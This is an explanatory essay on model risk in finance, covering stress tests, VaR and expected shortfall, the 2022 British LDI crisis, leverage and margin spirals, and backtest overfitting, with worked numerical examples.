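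In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their guidance on model risk management with a version meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion of assets. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* explains that supervisors may still object when poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026), the new guidance covers AI models except generative and agentic ones, on which the regulators plan to ask for comments.

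It's hard to say whether the 2011 guidance reduced losses, because large banks adopted it at about the same time and also had to raise more capital. The FDIC didn't extend it to the banks it supervises until 2017, but those banks are a weak comparison because most are smaller and use simpler models.

International rules made banks calculate a second VaR, called stressed VaR, for their current portfolio using price data from a year of severe stress. The invented fund from the first section holds $16 million of American and Japanese shares, with a one-day 99% VaR of $325,000. If the correlation between the two indices rose from -0.11 to 0.8 in the stressed year, that change alone would raise the VaR to $456,000. If both indices were also three times as volatile, the VaR would triple to about $1.37 million, or 68% of the fund's capital. If the managers applied their $350,000 limit to this stressed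 figure, the fund could hold only about $4.1 million of shares.

This corrects the tendency of VaR to be lowest just before a crisis, but it requires data from a past crisis. A bank that owned mortgage CDOs in 2006 had no record of how they behaved in a housing slump, so it would have had to use data from a stressed year for some other asset, much as UBS used corporate bond data for its ordinary VaR.

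The version of expected shortfall due to replace VaR in bank capital rules averages the losses on the worst 2.5% of days. If returns follow a normal distribution, the two measures are almost equal, with expected shortfall at 2.34 standard deviations and the 99% VaR at 2.33. For our fund, they are about $327,000 and $325,000. But if the five worst losses over 1,000 days were $3 million each, instead of the roughly $405,000 expected under a normal distribution, the VaR would stay the same because it depends only on where the worst 1% of days begins. Expected shortfall, which averages the worst 25 days, would rise to about $846,000. A bank using expected shortfall therefore can't hide a rare, enormous loss beyond the VaR threshold, provided that the loss appears in the data or the model.

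In a reverse stress test, a firm starts from its own failure, instead of a scenario, and works out what could cause it. Our fund fails if its shares fall 12.5%, which its managers might consider unlikely. Working backwards, they should notice that the fund's own selling could cause part of that fall. Suppose the shares drop 5% on bad news, leaving $1.2 million of capital and $15.2 million of shares, and the lender then raises its margin requirement to 20%. The fund must sell at least $9.2 million of shares. If it owned something harder to sell than index shares, and its selling pushed the price down by another 8%, an initial shock of 5% would ruin it.

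This comes closest to testing the dynamics that LTCM's stress tests left out. It still depends on someone thinking to include the lender, and on a guess about how far the selling would move the price.

### British pension funds in September 2022

A pension scheme that promises fixed or inflation-linked pensions needs more money today when long-term interest rates fall, because its investments will earn less before the pensions are due. Many British schemes protected themselves with liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow to buy long-dated British government bonds (gilts). Gilts rise in value when their yields fall, offsetting the higher cost of the pensions. When yields rise, the gilts lose value, but the pensions also cost less to provide.

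A hypothetical LDI fund holds £100 million of gilts and has £30 million of capital. If the gilts lose about 20% of their value for each percentage point rise in yields, a rise of 150 basis points (1.5 percentage points) wipes out the capital. Before the crisis, LDI funds commonly had enough capital to absorb a rise of roughly 100–150 basis points.

On 23 September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them, and gilt yields jumped. The Bank of England (2024) puts the largest ten-day move in the episode at slightly more than 115 basis points. In the example, a rise of 115 basis points costs the fund £23 million and leaves it with £7 million of capital against £77 million of gilts. The fund is still solvent, but its leverage has risen from 3.3 to 11. To restore its original leverage, it must raise about £16 million from its pension schemes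 or sell about £54 million of gilts.

Many schemes couldn't send the money in time, particularly small ones that shared a fund with many others. The funds began selling mostly the same long-dated gilts, and few other investors wanted to buy them. Prices fell, yields rose further, and more funds ran short. On 28 September the Bank of England announced that it would buy long-dated gilts to stop this liquidity spiral. It bought about £19 billion before stopping on 14 October.

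The funds' tests used a buffer of 100–150 basis points, which was close to the rise in yields that followed, and the funds' own selling caused part of that rise. Rising yields over most of 2022 had already used up some of the buffers, and the plan for restoring them assumed that pension schemes could find cash, or funds could sell gilts, within days. That assumption was reasonable for one fund in a normal market, but it failed when all the funds needed to restore their buffers at once.

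The episode is only a partial test of the post-2008 reforms, because most of them applied to banks. It is better evidence that the old problem can reappear in firms the reforms didn't cover. The pension schemes also had less reason to gamble than LTCM or the CDO desks, since they were borrowing to reduce a risk.

Regulators afterwards told LDI funds to hold enough collateral for a rise in yields of around 250 basis points, more than twice the 2022 move. In the example, the fund would need £50 million of capital for every £100 million of gilts. Regulators also expect pension schemes to be able to deliver more collateral within five days. The larger buffer leaves more room for error, and the five-day standard addresses slow delivery of collateral, one of the reasons the old buffer failed.

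### A stress test that included the other firms

The Bank of England then ran a new exercise, the system-wide exploratory scenario. It asked about 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses what they would do in the same crisis. The participants and their funds accounted for more than 60% of gilt trading in 2023 and over 90% of LDI funds that borrow.

The scenario lasted ten business days. Gilt yields rose by 115 basis points, the extra yield on sterling corporate bonds rose by 130, and a medium-sized hedge fund defaulted. In the first round, each firm reported its losses, the cash it would need, and what it would sell or borrow. The Bank compared the answers and scaled them up to the whole market. It then made the scenario worse to reflect what the firms had said they would do, and asked them to reconsider.

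The clearest mismatch was in repo, which is short-term borrowing secured with bonds. Many funds, insurers and other non-banks expected to borrow more this way during the crisis. The banks were willing to renew almost all the existing loans, but they would have lent more to fewer than one in five of these clients. They had the money, but after the hedge fund's default they worried about which client might default next. Each bank's caution was sensible, but most clients whose plans depended on a bigger loan would not have got one.

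Firms also overestimated increases in initial margin at clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and collect margin from both. The firms expected increases about as large as in earlier crises, but the clearing houses would have raised initial margin by less than 5%.

Taken together, the firms' answers revealed a risk in the corporate bond market. To rebuild their buffers, LDI funds would have asked pension schemes for £16.5 billion. Many schemes planned to withdraw the money from other funds, which would have forced corporate bond funds to sell about £7 billion of assets, perhaps half of them in sterling markets. Insurers and others wanted to sell too. The banks together were prepared to hold only about £4 billion of investment-grade sterling corporate bonds, and five of them accounted for 85% of that. The Bank of England concluded that this market could suddenly become illiquid.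 A pension scheme testing its own plan could not have discovered this, because it didn't know what the others intended to sell or what the banks would buy.

Gilts fared better. The expected sales used 70% of what banks were willing to take on before they demanded a wider gap between their buying and selling prices. If the markets in which banks hedge gilts had deteriorated badly, banks would have been willing to take on less, and the same sales would have been 130% of that smaller amount. The Bank credits larger LDI buffers for part of the result, which is some evidence, though from a simulation, that the reform after 2022 worked.

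The evidence is limited because it relies on what people said they would do. The Bank suspects that bank managers would be more cautious in a real crisis. It updated the scenario only once, so it captured the first reactions and some of the responses to them, but a real spiral can continue for many more rounds. The results also depended on what the firms owned on 31 October 2023. Hedge funds were then lending more cash through gilt repo than they borrowed, but they became large borrowers during 2024. The main finding about repo doesn't depend on precise forecasts, because the clients and the banks gave incompatible answers.

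Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE launches system-wide exploratory scenario exercise focussing on private markets* (2025) reports that the Bank of England began a second system-wide exercise in December 2025, this time on lending and investment outside public markets.

### Was LTCM an isolated case?

In *Hedge Funds and Financial Stability*, Alquist and Lewis (2025) argue that LTCM is the only hedge fund whose failure has threatened the wider financial system. Alquist works for the Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, and Lewis was consulting for it when they wrote the review. The association has an interest in lighter regulation, but most of the research they cite comes from academics and regulators, so readers can check it.

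They compare LTCM with four later cases:

- **Amaranth, 2006.** This hedge fund had $9.2 billion, about twice LTCM's capital, and had lost $6.6 billion on natural gas by the middle of September. Most of its trades went through clearing houses, which collected its losses every day, and other firms took over its positions without wider damage.
- **The "quant quake" of August 2007.** Several funds that chose shares by formula held similar positions. One or more began to sell on 6 August, which caused losses for the others and made them sell too. The press reported losses of 5–30% for the month at the largest funds. Prices recovered much of the fall on 10 August, by which time many of the funds had cut their positions and missed the recovery.
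- **US government bonds, March 2020.** Hedge funds reduced their holdings by nearly 20% at the start of the pandemic, but mutual funds and foreign central banks sold more.
- **Archegos, 2021.** This firm managed one man's fortune and made concentrated bets on a few shares with borrowed money. Its failure cost its banks more than $10 billion, which they had enough capital to absorb.

This argument is fairly persuasive about danger to the financial system. Clearing houses and better-capitalized banks seem to have contained losses that might have spread in 1998. But it doesn't follow that LTCM's plan failed for unusual reasons. Alquist and Lewis themselves call the quant quake a near-perfect example of the loop between forced sales and falling prices. A count of how often that loop causes carefully tested plans to fail should include the quant quake alongside LTCM, even though it hardly affected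 the rest of the economy.

Their treatment of Archegos is less convincing. They write that it would have followed proper risk limits if it had been a hedge fund, because institutional investors insist on them. But Amaranth was a hedge fund, and they blame its losses partly on failures of internal risk management. Archegos also shows the risk of relying on better checks alone, because Credit Suisse's systems correctly reported that Archegos had broken its risk limits, but the bank's managers didn't act.

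### Choosing cases because they failed

Both sides of this argument take their examples from well-known disasters. Researchers seldom write case studies of models that worked, such as one used to manage a portfolio that earned 7% a year and closed on schedule.

Studying only the failed plans that had passed their tests can make good tests look useless. Suppose 1,000 managers each propose a plan, and 157 of the plans would fail. Tests reject 300 plans, including 150 of the bad ones, and the managers carry out the other 700, of which seven fail. A historian who studies those seven will find that all of them passed their tests. But if the managers had rejected 300 plans at random, about 110 of the remaining 700 would have failed, and all of those would have "passed" too. The historian can therefore learn almost nothing about how good the tests were from the fact that the failed plans passed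 them. To judge the tests, the historian also needs the plans that were rejected and the ones that succeeded, and firms rarely publish either.

The Senior Supervisors Group avoided part of the problem by including firms that did well. But it chose a year in which a whole market collapsed, so its comparison is weak evidence of how much the same checks would cost or save in an ordinary year. A firm that valued every security itself in 2004 would have paid for the extra staff and probably earned less than its rivals.

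Case histories can also leave out failures. Alquist and Lewis cite an estimate that about 1,700 hedge funds, 18% of those active in 2007, failed in 2008. Some presumably had bad models, while others had sound models but failed because investors wanted their money back. Hardly any were investigated as closely as LTCM, so nobody can say how many failed for each reason.

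## Theory: how acting on a model changes the market it describes

Economists have worked out fairly precisely how forced selling can ruin a fund. The simplest model involves only one fund and a little arithmetic.

### Selling to stay within a leverage limit

A fund has assets of 100 and capital of 4, so it owes 96 and its leverage is 25 to 1, the most its lender allows. If the price of its assets falls 1%, the assets are worth 99 and the capital is 3. At 25 to 1, capital of 3 supports assets of only 75, so the fund must sell 24, almost a quarter of what it owns.

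If buyers are scarce, the sale lowers the price again. Write L for the leverage limit, A for the fund's assets, and λ for the fraction by which selling one unit lowers the price. A loss of ℓ reduces the assets that the fund may hold by Lℓ. The loss has already removed ℓ of that, so the fund sells (L−1)ℓ. This lowers the price by λ(L−1)ℓ and costs the fund a further

(L−1)λA × ℓ

To a first approximation, each round of losses is therefore (L−1)λA times the last. Call this ratio r. If r is below 1, the rounds get smaller and the total loss is

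ℓ + rℓ + r²ℓ + … = ℓ/(1−r)

For this fund, r is 24 × 100 × λ, or 2,400λ. Suppose selling one unit, which is 1% of the fund's original assets, lowers the price by about 0.02%. Then r is about 0.5, and the first loss of 1 grows to 2. If r is 0.75, the loss grows to 4, which is all the fund's capital. As r approaches 1, the total loss grows without limit.

The formula exaggerates large losses, because it keeps A constant although the fund shrinks as it sells. If we update A after every round, the first loss of 1 grows to about 1.55 instead of 2 when r starts at 0.5. (This ignores the lower price that the fund gets on the units it is selling.) The formula is more accurate for small shocks when r is well below 1. The next table starts with a price fall of only 0.1%, which at first costs the fund 0.1:

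| r at the start | Total loss by the formula | Total loss as the fund shrinks | Share of capital lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 15% |
| 1 | No limit | 0.86 | 22% |
| 2 | No limit | 3.52 | 88% |

When r is 2, the losses grow each round until the fund has sold about half its assets. A price move of a size seen on most days then costs the fund 88% of its capital. The second and last rows differ only in λ, which is about 0.02% in one and 0.08% in the other.

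Other funds raise the ratio too. Suppose ten identical funds own the same asset and all sell after the first loss. The price then falls ten times as far, so r is ten times as large. A fund that measured λ perfectly but looked only at its own holdings might calculate an r of 0.2 and expect to lose 0.12 after a 0.1% fall, but it would lose 3.52.

Investors with moderate leverage can be forced to sell in this way even when no lender is demanding repayment. Jorion's *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems* gives the example of an investor who has $100, borrows another $100, and wants to keep her assets at twice her capital. If her assets fall 20%, they are worth $160 and her capital is $60, so she has to sell $40 of them. Stop-loss rules and trend-following strategies also make traders sell after a fall, and both are much older than VaR.

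### When lenders raise their margins

So far the leverage limit has stayed at 25 to 1, but in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model lenders can change it. Some customers want to sell before the customers who want to buy have arrived. Traders use borrowed money to buy from the first group and hold the asset until the second group arrives. The margin is itself a VaR, because lenders set it so that the price has only a small chance, such as 1%, of moving against the trader by more than that amount.

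How lenders respond depends on how much they know. A lender who knows what the asset is worth can see that a price below that value will probably recover, and asks for less margin. A lender who sees only prices reads a large fall as a sign of bad news and further volatility, and asks for more margin. Higher margins force traders to buy less when sellers most need buyers.

Brunnermeier and Pedersen give a numerical example of the second case. The price was 130, and the asset is now worth 120. Customers want to sell 30 units at a price of 120, and somewhat fewer if the price is lower. The traders have capital of 900. For each unit, the lenders ask for a margin of roughly

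2.326 × (10 + 0.3 × the change in price from 130)

where 2.326 is the same multiple as in a 99% VaR. Their assumptions give these figures:

| Price | Margin per unit | Units the traders can afford | Units customers want to sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 30.2 | 29.8 | 30.0 |
| 110 | 37.2 | 24.2 | 27.6 |
| 105 | 40.7 | 22.1 | 26.4 |

At a price of 120, the traders can buy almost everything customers want to sell (the exact margin is slightly lower than this formula gives). At 110 the asset is a bargain, but the traders can't afford all the units on offer, so the price keeps falling until it settles at about 94. Once the price is below about 100, the lenders begin to suspect that a rush of sellers caused the fall, and they lower the margin.

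The same asset therefore has two stable prices, 120 and about 94. If the traders then lose 150 in another business, they can buy only about 25 units at 120 with their remaining 750, so the higher price is no longer possible. The asset now trades 22% below its value, though nothing about the asset has changed.

This jump is a serious problem for anyone who tests a plan on past prices. In this model, as long as the traders have plenty of capital, small changes in that capital do not affect the price. A researcher with years of data from such a period would correctly find no connection between capital and price.

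Two loops reinforce each other. In the loss spiral, falling prices reduce traders' capital and make them sell, as in the fund with the fixed leverage limit. In the margin spiral, lenders respond to falling prices by lending less.

The model also explains how unrelated assets can start to fall together. In equilibrium, the gap between an asset's price and its value is

m × (φ − 1)

where m is the asset's margin and φ is what an extra dollar of capital is worth to the traders. If an extra dollar would earn them 10 cents, φ is 1.1. An asset with a margin of 10 then trades 1 below its value, and an asset with a margin of 40 trades 4 below. When traders run short of capital, φ rises for everything they trade. Two assets can therefore become correlated because they have the same owners, which is one way that LTCM's correlations could have jumped without any economic link between its positions.

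There is good evidence that lenders behave like this. Brunnermeier and Pedersen show that the margin on S&P 500 futures rose during the crises of 1987, 1990, 1998 and 2007. In October 1987 it went from $5,000 to $15,000 a contract. But volatility was also higher in those months, so careful lenders would have raised margins even without a spiral.

The evidence on the size of the effect is weaker. Brunnermeier and Pedersen point out that subprime losses of several hundred billion dollars preceded a fall of more than $8 trillion in share prices. Spirals may explain some of the difference, but so may the recession investors expected.

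### Shared risk limits and calm data

The economists Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin give a more general account, which they call endogenous risk. In their view, traders who follow similar risk limits create much of the danger that the limits are meant to control.

Suppose several banks together own $300 billion of an asset, and each has a limit on its VaR. Their estimate of the asset's daily volatility rises from 1% to 1.2%, so VaR rises by a fifth. If every bank was using 80% of its limit, it is now using 96%, and none has to sell. If every bank was already at its limit, the same increase forces each to sell one-sixth of its holding, $50 billion in total.

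A statistician who studies the calm years will see only how banks behave below their limits. She'll find that a moderate rise in volatility causes little selling, and perhaps that banks tend to buy when the price dips. Both findings are true of those years but stop being true when the banks reach their limits. Britain's pension funds were in a similar position in September 2022, when they all had to rebuild their buffers at once.

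Endogenous risk also complicates the advice to update volatility estimates quickly, which seemed to follow from the banks' VaR records. If VaR limits do make banks sell, faster updates will make them all sell sooner. A change that improves every bank's backtest could therefore make the market more fragile. Jorion argues that when regulators base capital requirements on VaR, accuracy should come second to stability.

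### Checking a model against rivals' prices

Traders know that their models can be wrong, and some use the market to check them. *From dissonance to resonance* (Beunza and Stark, 2012) describes this practice at a large investment bank on Wall Street. The two sociologists visited its trading room more than sixty times between 1999 and 2003, concentrating on the merger arbitrage desk.

Merger arbitrageurs bet on whether companies will complete a merger that they have announced. Suppose a company's shares cost $40 before a bid worth $50, and now cost $48. If the shares would fall back to $40 without the merger, the price implies a probability of

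(48 − 40)/(50 − 40) = 80%

When a trader's model gives an event a 95% probability but market prices imply a different one, the trader has reason to wonder what others know. Beunza and Stark call this use of prices reflexive modelling.

One morning in March 2003, the desk bought shares in Whitman Education, a company that a competitor had just agreed to buy. The gap between Whitman's price and the value of the bid was a generous 10%. By noon it had not narrowed, and the senior trader asked, "Are we missing something?" The traders first doubted their model and searched a news database, but found nothing new. They then doubted the price they were using to check the model and phoned a broker, who told them that hardly any other arbitrageurs were trading the shares. They decided that the price did not reflect any information held by their rivals, and they bought more.

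The check fails if the rivals have made the same mistake. In June 2001 the European Commission opposed General Electric's purchase of Honeywell. Honeywell's shares fell by more than 10%, and professional arbitrageurs lost more than $2.8 billion. The loss cancelled their profits for the quarter, according to Beunza and Stark (2009) in *Reflexivity and Systemic Risk in Quantitative Finance*. The bank they studied lost $6 million.

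Athenarium's blog post *Financial pandemonium* quotes an explanation of how arbitrageurs misjudged the bid for Honeywell. The American and European authorities had always coordinated before, and the Americans had already approved the deal. Arbitrageurs who relied on that precedent bought Honeywell, which narrowed the gap between its price and the bid. Others took the narrow gap as a sign that their own estimates were right and increased their positions.

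Each trading desk had built its own estimate, but from the same past mergers. When rivals have learned from the same precedents, comparing a model with the market price is close to internal validation, even though it looks like an external test.

One merger is limited evidence. Beunza and Stark weren't in the trading room when the merger collapsed, so they reconstructed the events later. They also think that checking prices improves traders' results overall, and they cite a count of only fifteen such "arbitrage disasters" between 1984 and 2004. The Honeywell case differs from the spirals because the Commission decided more or less independently of the traders' bets. The traders' positions made the loss larger but didn't cause the event they had failed to predict.

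### The losses of August 2007

The quantitative share funds that lost money in August 2007 provide a better test of the spirals, because their positions protected them from most ordinary bad news. They bought some shares and short-sold others in roughly equal amounts, so if the whole market fell, their gains on the shorted shares would largely offset their losses on the shares they owned. They would lose heavily only if the shares they owned fell relative to the ones they had shorted. Funds closing such positions would cause this, because closing them means selling the owned shares and buying back the shorted ones.

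On Alquist and Lewis's account, that is what happened in the week of 6 August, before prices recovered much of the fall.

In *When Everyone Runs for the Exit* (2009), the economist Lasse Pedersen simulates a trading strategy over the same days. The strategy invests in large American companies and combines two common approaches, value (buying shares that look cheap) and momentum (buying shares that have recently risen), while short-selling the opposite kinds of share. Pedersen scales it to a volatility of 6% a year, or about 0.4% a day. He plots its return from 3 to 14 August beside the price path that his earlier model with Brunnermeier predicts when every trader tries to exit at the same time.

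This kind of simulation uses share prices, so it doesn't depend on which funds chose to publish their losses. It also shows how the strategy itself performed, separately from any fund's decision to sell, but it can't show who sold first or why.

The rebound is the most useful evidence, because prices probably would not have recovered within days if investors had learned something bad about the companies these funds owned. Brunnermeier and Pedersen would expect a fall to reverse soon after the selling stops, and they cite the episode as one in which traders' access to money moved prices more than news did. But this is one episode, and economists who already knew about it could choose a model that fit it.

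Suppose a fund with capital of 100 owns shares worth 400 and has sold short another 400. If the shares it owns fall by 3% and the others don't move, it loses 12. A fund that keeps all its positions gets the 12 back when prices rebound. A fund that closes half of them at the bottom gets back only 6, and ends the week 6% poorer even though every price is back where it started. Both funds used the same model of share prices, and it turned out to be right, but only the first was able to wait for the rebound with all its positions intact.

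### Do VaR limits make banks sell together?

After 1998, several critics blamed VaR for the turmoil. In their account, a shock such as Russia's default raises volatility, which pushes some banks over their VaR limits. When those banks sell, volatility and correlations rise further, which pushes more banks over their limits. Jorion calls this the "vicious circle" hypothesis and raises three objections to it.

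The first condition for this feedback loop is that banks own similar assets. If one bank needs to sell what another needs to buy, they can trade with each other and the price hardly moves.

He also argues that the VaR-based capital rules didn't force anyone to sell in 1998. They applied to commercial banks but not to hedge funds or investment banks, and the commercial banks held far more capital than the rules required. Market risk accounted for only about 2% of large American banks' total capital requirement.

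His third objection is that the capital charge moved too slowly. It was the larger of the previous day's VaR and at least three times the average VaR over the previous 60 days. The average therefore determined the charge unless VaR rose to more than 3.1 times its previous level in a day. For a bank that gives each day of the past year equal weight, that would take a one-day price move of 46.5 daily standard deviations. Jorion calculates that, for a fixed holding of American shares, the charge peaked at the end of November 1998, when the crisis was over.

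These are strong arguments against blaming the capital rules, but weaker as a defence of every kind of risk limit. Some of the traders MacKenzie interviewed described VaR limits on individual desks, which don't have to use a 60-day average. Jorion could reply that regulators made banks use the same VaR for their own decisions as for their capital, so the daily figure was also slow to change. The VaR of the five banks that O'Brien and Szerszen studied took months to rise, which supports him. But a lender can raise a hedge fund's margin within days, so the vicious circle is more plausible for traders who depend on such lenders than for commercial banks with spare capital.

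Jorion (2007) later tested the first objection in *Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk*. Banks keep their positions secret, so he looked at whether their trading revenues rose and fell together. He used quarterly figures from eleven large American banks between March 1995 and September 2003, and divided each bank's revenue by its trading assets. He also examined changes in the banks' market risk charges, starting in 1998.

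| What Jorion compared | Average correlation between banks |
|---|---|
| All trading revenue | 0.163 |
| Bonds and other fixed income | 0.069 |
| Currencies | 0.073 |
| Shares | 0.149 |
| Commodities | -0.039 |
| Changes in the market risk charge | -0.033 |

These correlations are low, and Jorion concludes that the vicious circle has no empirical support. Between June and September 1998, when the critics would expect a jump, the total risk charge rose by only 4.5%. He also cites an earlier study of large traders in American futures markets, which found that changes in daily positions within groups such as hedge funds or commercial banks had an average correlation close to zero.

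JP Morgan Chase and Bank of America were the one large exception, with a correlation of 0.709. Together they held 69% of the trading assets in the sample. An average over eleven banks gives a small bank as much weight as JP Morgan, but a sale by JP Morgan moves the price much more.

A more basic problem is that the theory predicts low correlations until traders reach their limits, so the average need not be high. If the eleven banks' results were independent in 34 quarters and every bank lost three standard deviations in the 35th, the average correlation over the whole period would be only about 0.2. Jorion acknowledges that his sample is too short to study correlations in extreme periods, and that quarterly data may hide some of the risk. The fall and rebound of August 2007 took less than a week and could barely show in a quarterly result.

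His data are still useful evidence about 1998. In the third quarter of that year, the banks' combined trading revenue was slightly negative, for the only time in the sample. The simple average across banks fell only a little, so the decline was mostly at the largest banks. That doesn't look like all eleven banks rushing to sell the same assets. But the sample ends in 2003, before banks built up large holdings of mortgage CDOs, so it can't show that their positions stayed different.

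Economists also disagree about whether automatic selling rules make markets more volatile. The best-known example is portfolio insurance, a strategy that aims to limit losses by selling shares as prices fall. An official American report blamed it for the stock-market crash of October 1987. Jorion cites a study by Richard Roll, which found that the five national markets where investors used portfolio insurance fell less on average than the 18 where they didn't. He also cites a theoretical model by Suleyman Basak in which portfolio insurance lowers volatility. Roll's comparison is only suggestive, because the countries differed in many other ways and a fall that started in one market could spread to the rest. But it does show that a feedback loop's plausibility in theory isn't enough to establish that it was important in a particular crash.

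### What a trader can't observe

A trader who accepted all of this theory would still find it hard to use. She knows her own assets and leverage. To calculate r for the whole market, she would also need to know:

- how much of the same asset other traders own, and how much of it they have bought with borrowed money
- how close they are to their leverage, margin and VaR limits, and what they would sell first if they reached them
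- how quickly their lenders would raise margins, which depends partly on whether the lenders believe that a price fall reflects bad news
- how far each sale would lower the price during a crisis, when some of the usual buyers have become sellers.

She can estimate the last of these from her own past trades, but she made most of those trades in ordinary conditions. In the first example, estimating 0.02% when the true value was 0.08% made the difference between losing 5% of the capital and losing 88%.

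The other traders' positions and limits are even harder to find out. Firms have good reason to keep them secret, as LTCM found when rivals learned from its fax to investors that it was in trouble. A trader has to rely on rumours and prices, but a regulator can require firms to report their positions and limits, or ask them what they would do, as the Bank of England did in its system-wide exercise.

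Merger arbitrageurs can infer from prices what their rivals believe, but not how long those rivals could fund their positions. Two markets could have identical price histories for years even if funds were leveraged up to 5 to 1 in one and up to 25 to 1 in the other, and a backtest would give the same result in both.

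## Tested and realized performance of selected strategies

A backtest can mislead even if traders don't react to one another. Managers usually test many plans and carry out the one with the best result, and part of that result is probably luck. The CDO issuers exploited a model's errors on purpose when they used the rating agencies' software to search for the highest-yielding pool that would still pass, but choosing the plan with the best test result exploits a test's errors even when nobody intends it.

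### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that the problem affects any decision in which someone estimates the value of several options and picks the highest. Suppose option i has a true value μᵢ, and the model's estimate of it is

Vᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ

where the error εᵢ averages zero, so the model doesn't favour any option. Call the option with the highest estimate c (for chosen) and the one that is truly best b. By definition V_c is never below V_b, so on average it is at least μ_b. The true value of the chosen option can't be above μ_b. Therefore

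average of V_c ≥ μ_b ≥ average of μ_c

The chosen option is worth less on average than its estimate, unless the errors never change which option comes out on top.

If three options are all worth zero and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. This overestimate shrinks when the options differ in value. With two options, it averages 0.56 if they are equally good, 0.21 if one is better by 2, and 0.06 if one is better by 3. Smith and Winkler found this pattern in a simulation, and it held after they corrected an error in the numbers in 2007.

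If the errors are about equally large for every option, the highest estimate is still the best bet, though the manager will expect too much from it. But if some estimates are much less certain than others, she can also choose badly. Suppose one option is known to be worth 0.5, and ten others are worth nothing but have estimates with an error of 1. At least one of the ten will have an estimate above 0.5 about 97% of the time.

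### The best of 100 worthless strategies

Investors usually compare strategies by their Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the interest rate on cash, divided by the standard deviation of that return. A strategy that beats cash by 5% a year with a standard deviation of 10% has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

Over T years, the average annual return has a standard error of σ/√T, where σ is the annual volatility. Dividing by σ gives a standard error of about 1/√T in the Sharpe ratio, or 0.45 for five years of data. If 100 independent strategies all have a true Sharpe ratio of zero, their measured ratios over five years will scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.45. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest measured Sharpe ratio should be about 2.5/√5, or 1.1.

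The same calculation for other cases gives the expected Sharpe ratio of the best worthless strategy:

| Strategies tried | 5 years of data | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 1.02 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 1.72 | 1.22 | 0.86 |

Backtest overfitting means picking a strategy because it fits the accidents of past data. *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance* (Bailey, Ger and colleagues, 2014) presents an online tool that demonstrates it. The tool generates a random series of prices, searches for the trading rule that would have earned the most, and then tests that rule on a second random series, where it usually does poorly. Nobody in this artificial market copies the rule, and conditions don't change, so overfitting is the only possible cause of the poor performance.

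An investor who sees a Sharpe ratio of 1.1 needs to know how many strategies the seller tried. A single worthless strategy has about a 0.6% chance of doing that well over five years, but the best of 100 such strategies has a 46% chance. According to *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014), analysts rarely report how many strategies they tried.

### Choosing positions by their measured risk

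Selection distorts estimates of risk too. Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long‐Term Capital Management*, criticizes LTCM for using one covariance matrix, a table that combines the assets' volatilities with the correlations between them, both to choose positions and to measure their risk. He argues that a fund that does this will take its largest positions in assets that look safe in the matrix, including those that look safe only because of an error.

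In a convergence trade, a fund underestimates its risk if it overestimates the correlation between the two assets. Suppose both have an annual volatility of 10% and a correlation of ρ. The gap between their returns then has a volatility of

10% × √(2(1 − ρ))

which is 4.5% if the correlation is 0.9. A fund that estimates the correlation at 0.95 will get 3.2%.

Now add a second pair of assets, unrelated to the first, with the same volatilities and the same true correlation of 0.9. This time the fund's estimate is 0.85. Its two errors average zero. Both pairs offer the same expected profit per dollar, so the standard formula for an efficient portfolio sizes each trade in inverse proportion to its measured variance. The first trade appears to have a third of the second's variance, so the fund makes it three times as large:

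| Size of the two trades | Measured annual volatility | True annual volatility |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million each | $12.6 million | $12.6 million |
| $300 million and $100 million | $11.0 million | $14.1 million |

The fund's risk measurement is exact for an even split, but when the fund chooses position sizes using the same numbers it uses to measure risk, its actual risk is 29% higher than measured.

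LTCM guarded against a different mistake by assuming higher correlations between its trades. For the two halves of one trade, the cautious assumption is a lower correlation, and the partners partly allowed for this by assuming a more volatile swap spread. Jorion worked from public information, and the partners also relied on their own judgement, so nobody outside the firm can say how much of LTCM's misjudgement came from this bias. Jorion also blames the fund's short price history and the concentration of its risks. He adds that choosing positions this way favours strategies such as selling options, which look safely profitable in recent data but are bets against extreme events.

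A single matrix also averages over calm and turbulent months. In *Optimal Portfolios in Good and Bad Times*, Chow, Jacquier and colleagues (1999) examined eight kinds of asset from 1988 to September 1998, using benchmarks from Harvard's endowment fund. They picked out the 27 of the 129 months in which the returns, taken together, were most unusual. Average volatility was 18.3% in those months, against 11.7% over the whole period. The average correlation rose only from 0.12 to 0.14, or from 0.17 to 0.23 without commodities. Some of this contrast is an artefact, because months chosen for being unusual will have higher volatility and, as Chow and colleagues note, higher correlations even if the market hasn't changed.

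### What happened after launch

Investment banks sell fixed-rule strategies to pension funds and other institutions, and advertise them with backtests. The launch date separates simulated from realized performance, so researchers can use these products to measure how much of the backtested performance continues after launch.

Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez compared the backtested and live performance of 215 strategies from 15 banks. The median Sharpe ratio was 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live, according to LeCompte in *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*. Alpha Architect (2018) quotes a median deterioration of 73% from the study's own summary. According to Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017), the backtests averaged 10.7 years and the live records 4.6, and the researchers selected the 215 strategies from about 3,000 because those had enough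 data.

Chance alone could produce a fall this large, but only after a long search. If every variant a bank tried had a true Sharpe ratio of 0.31, the bank would have to try more than 300 independent variants for the best one to show a ratio of 1.20 over 10.7 years. A computer can easily test that many, but variants of one idea are usually too similar to count as independent.

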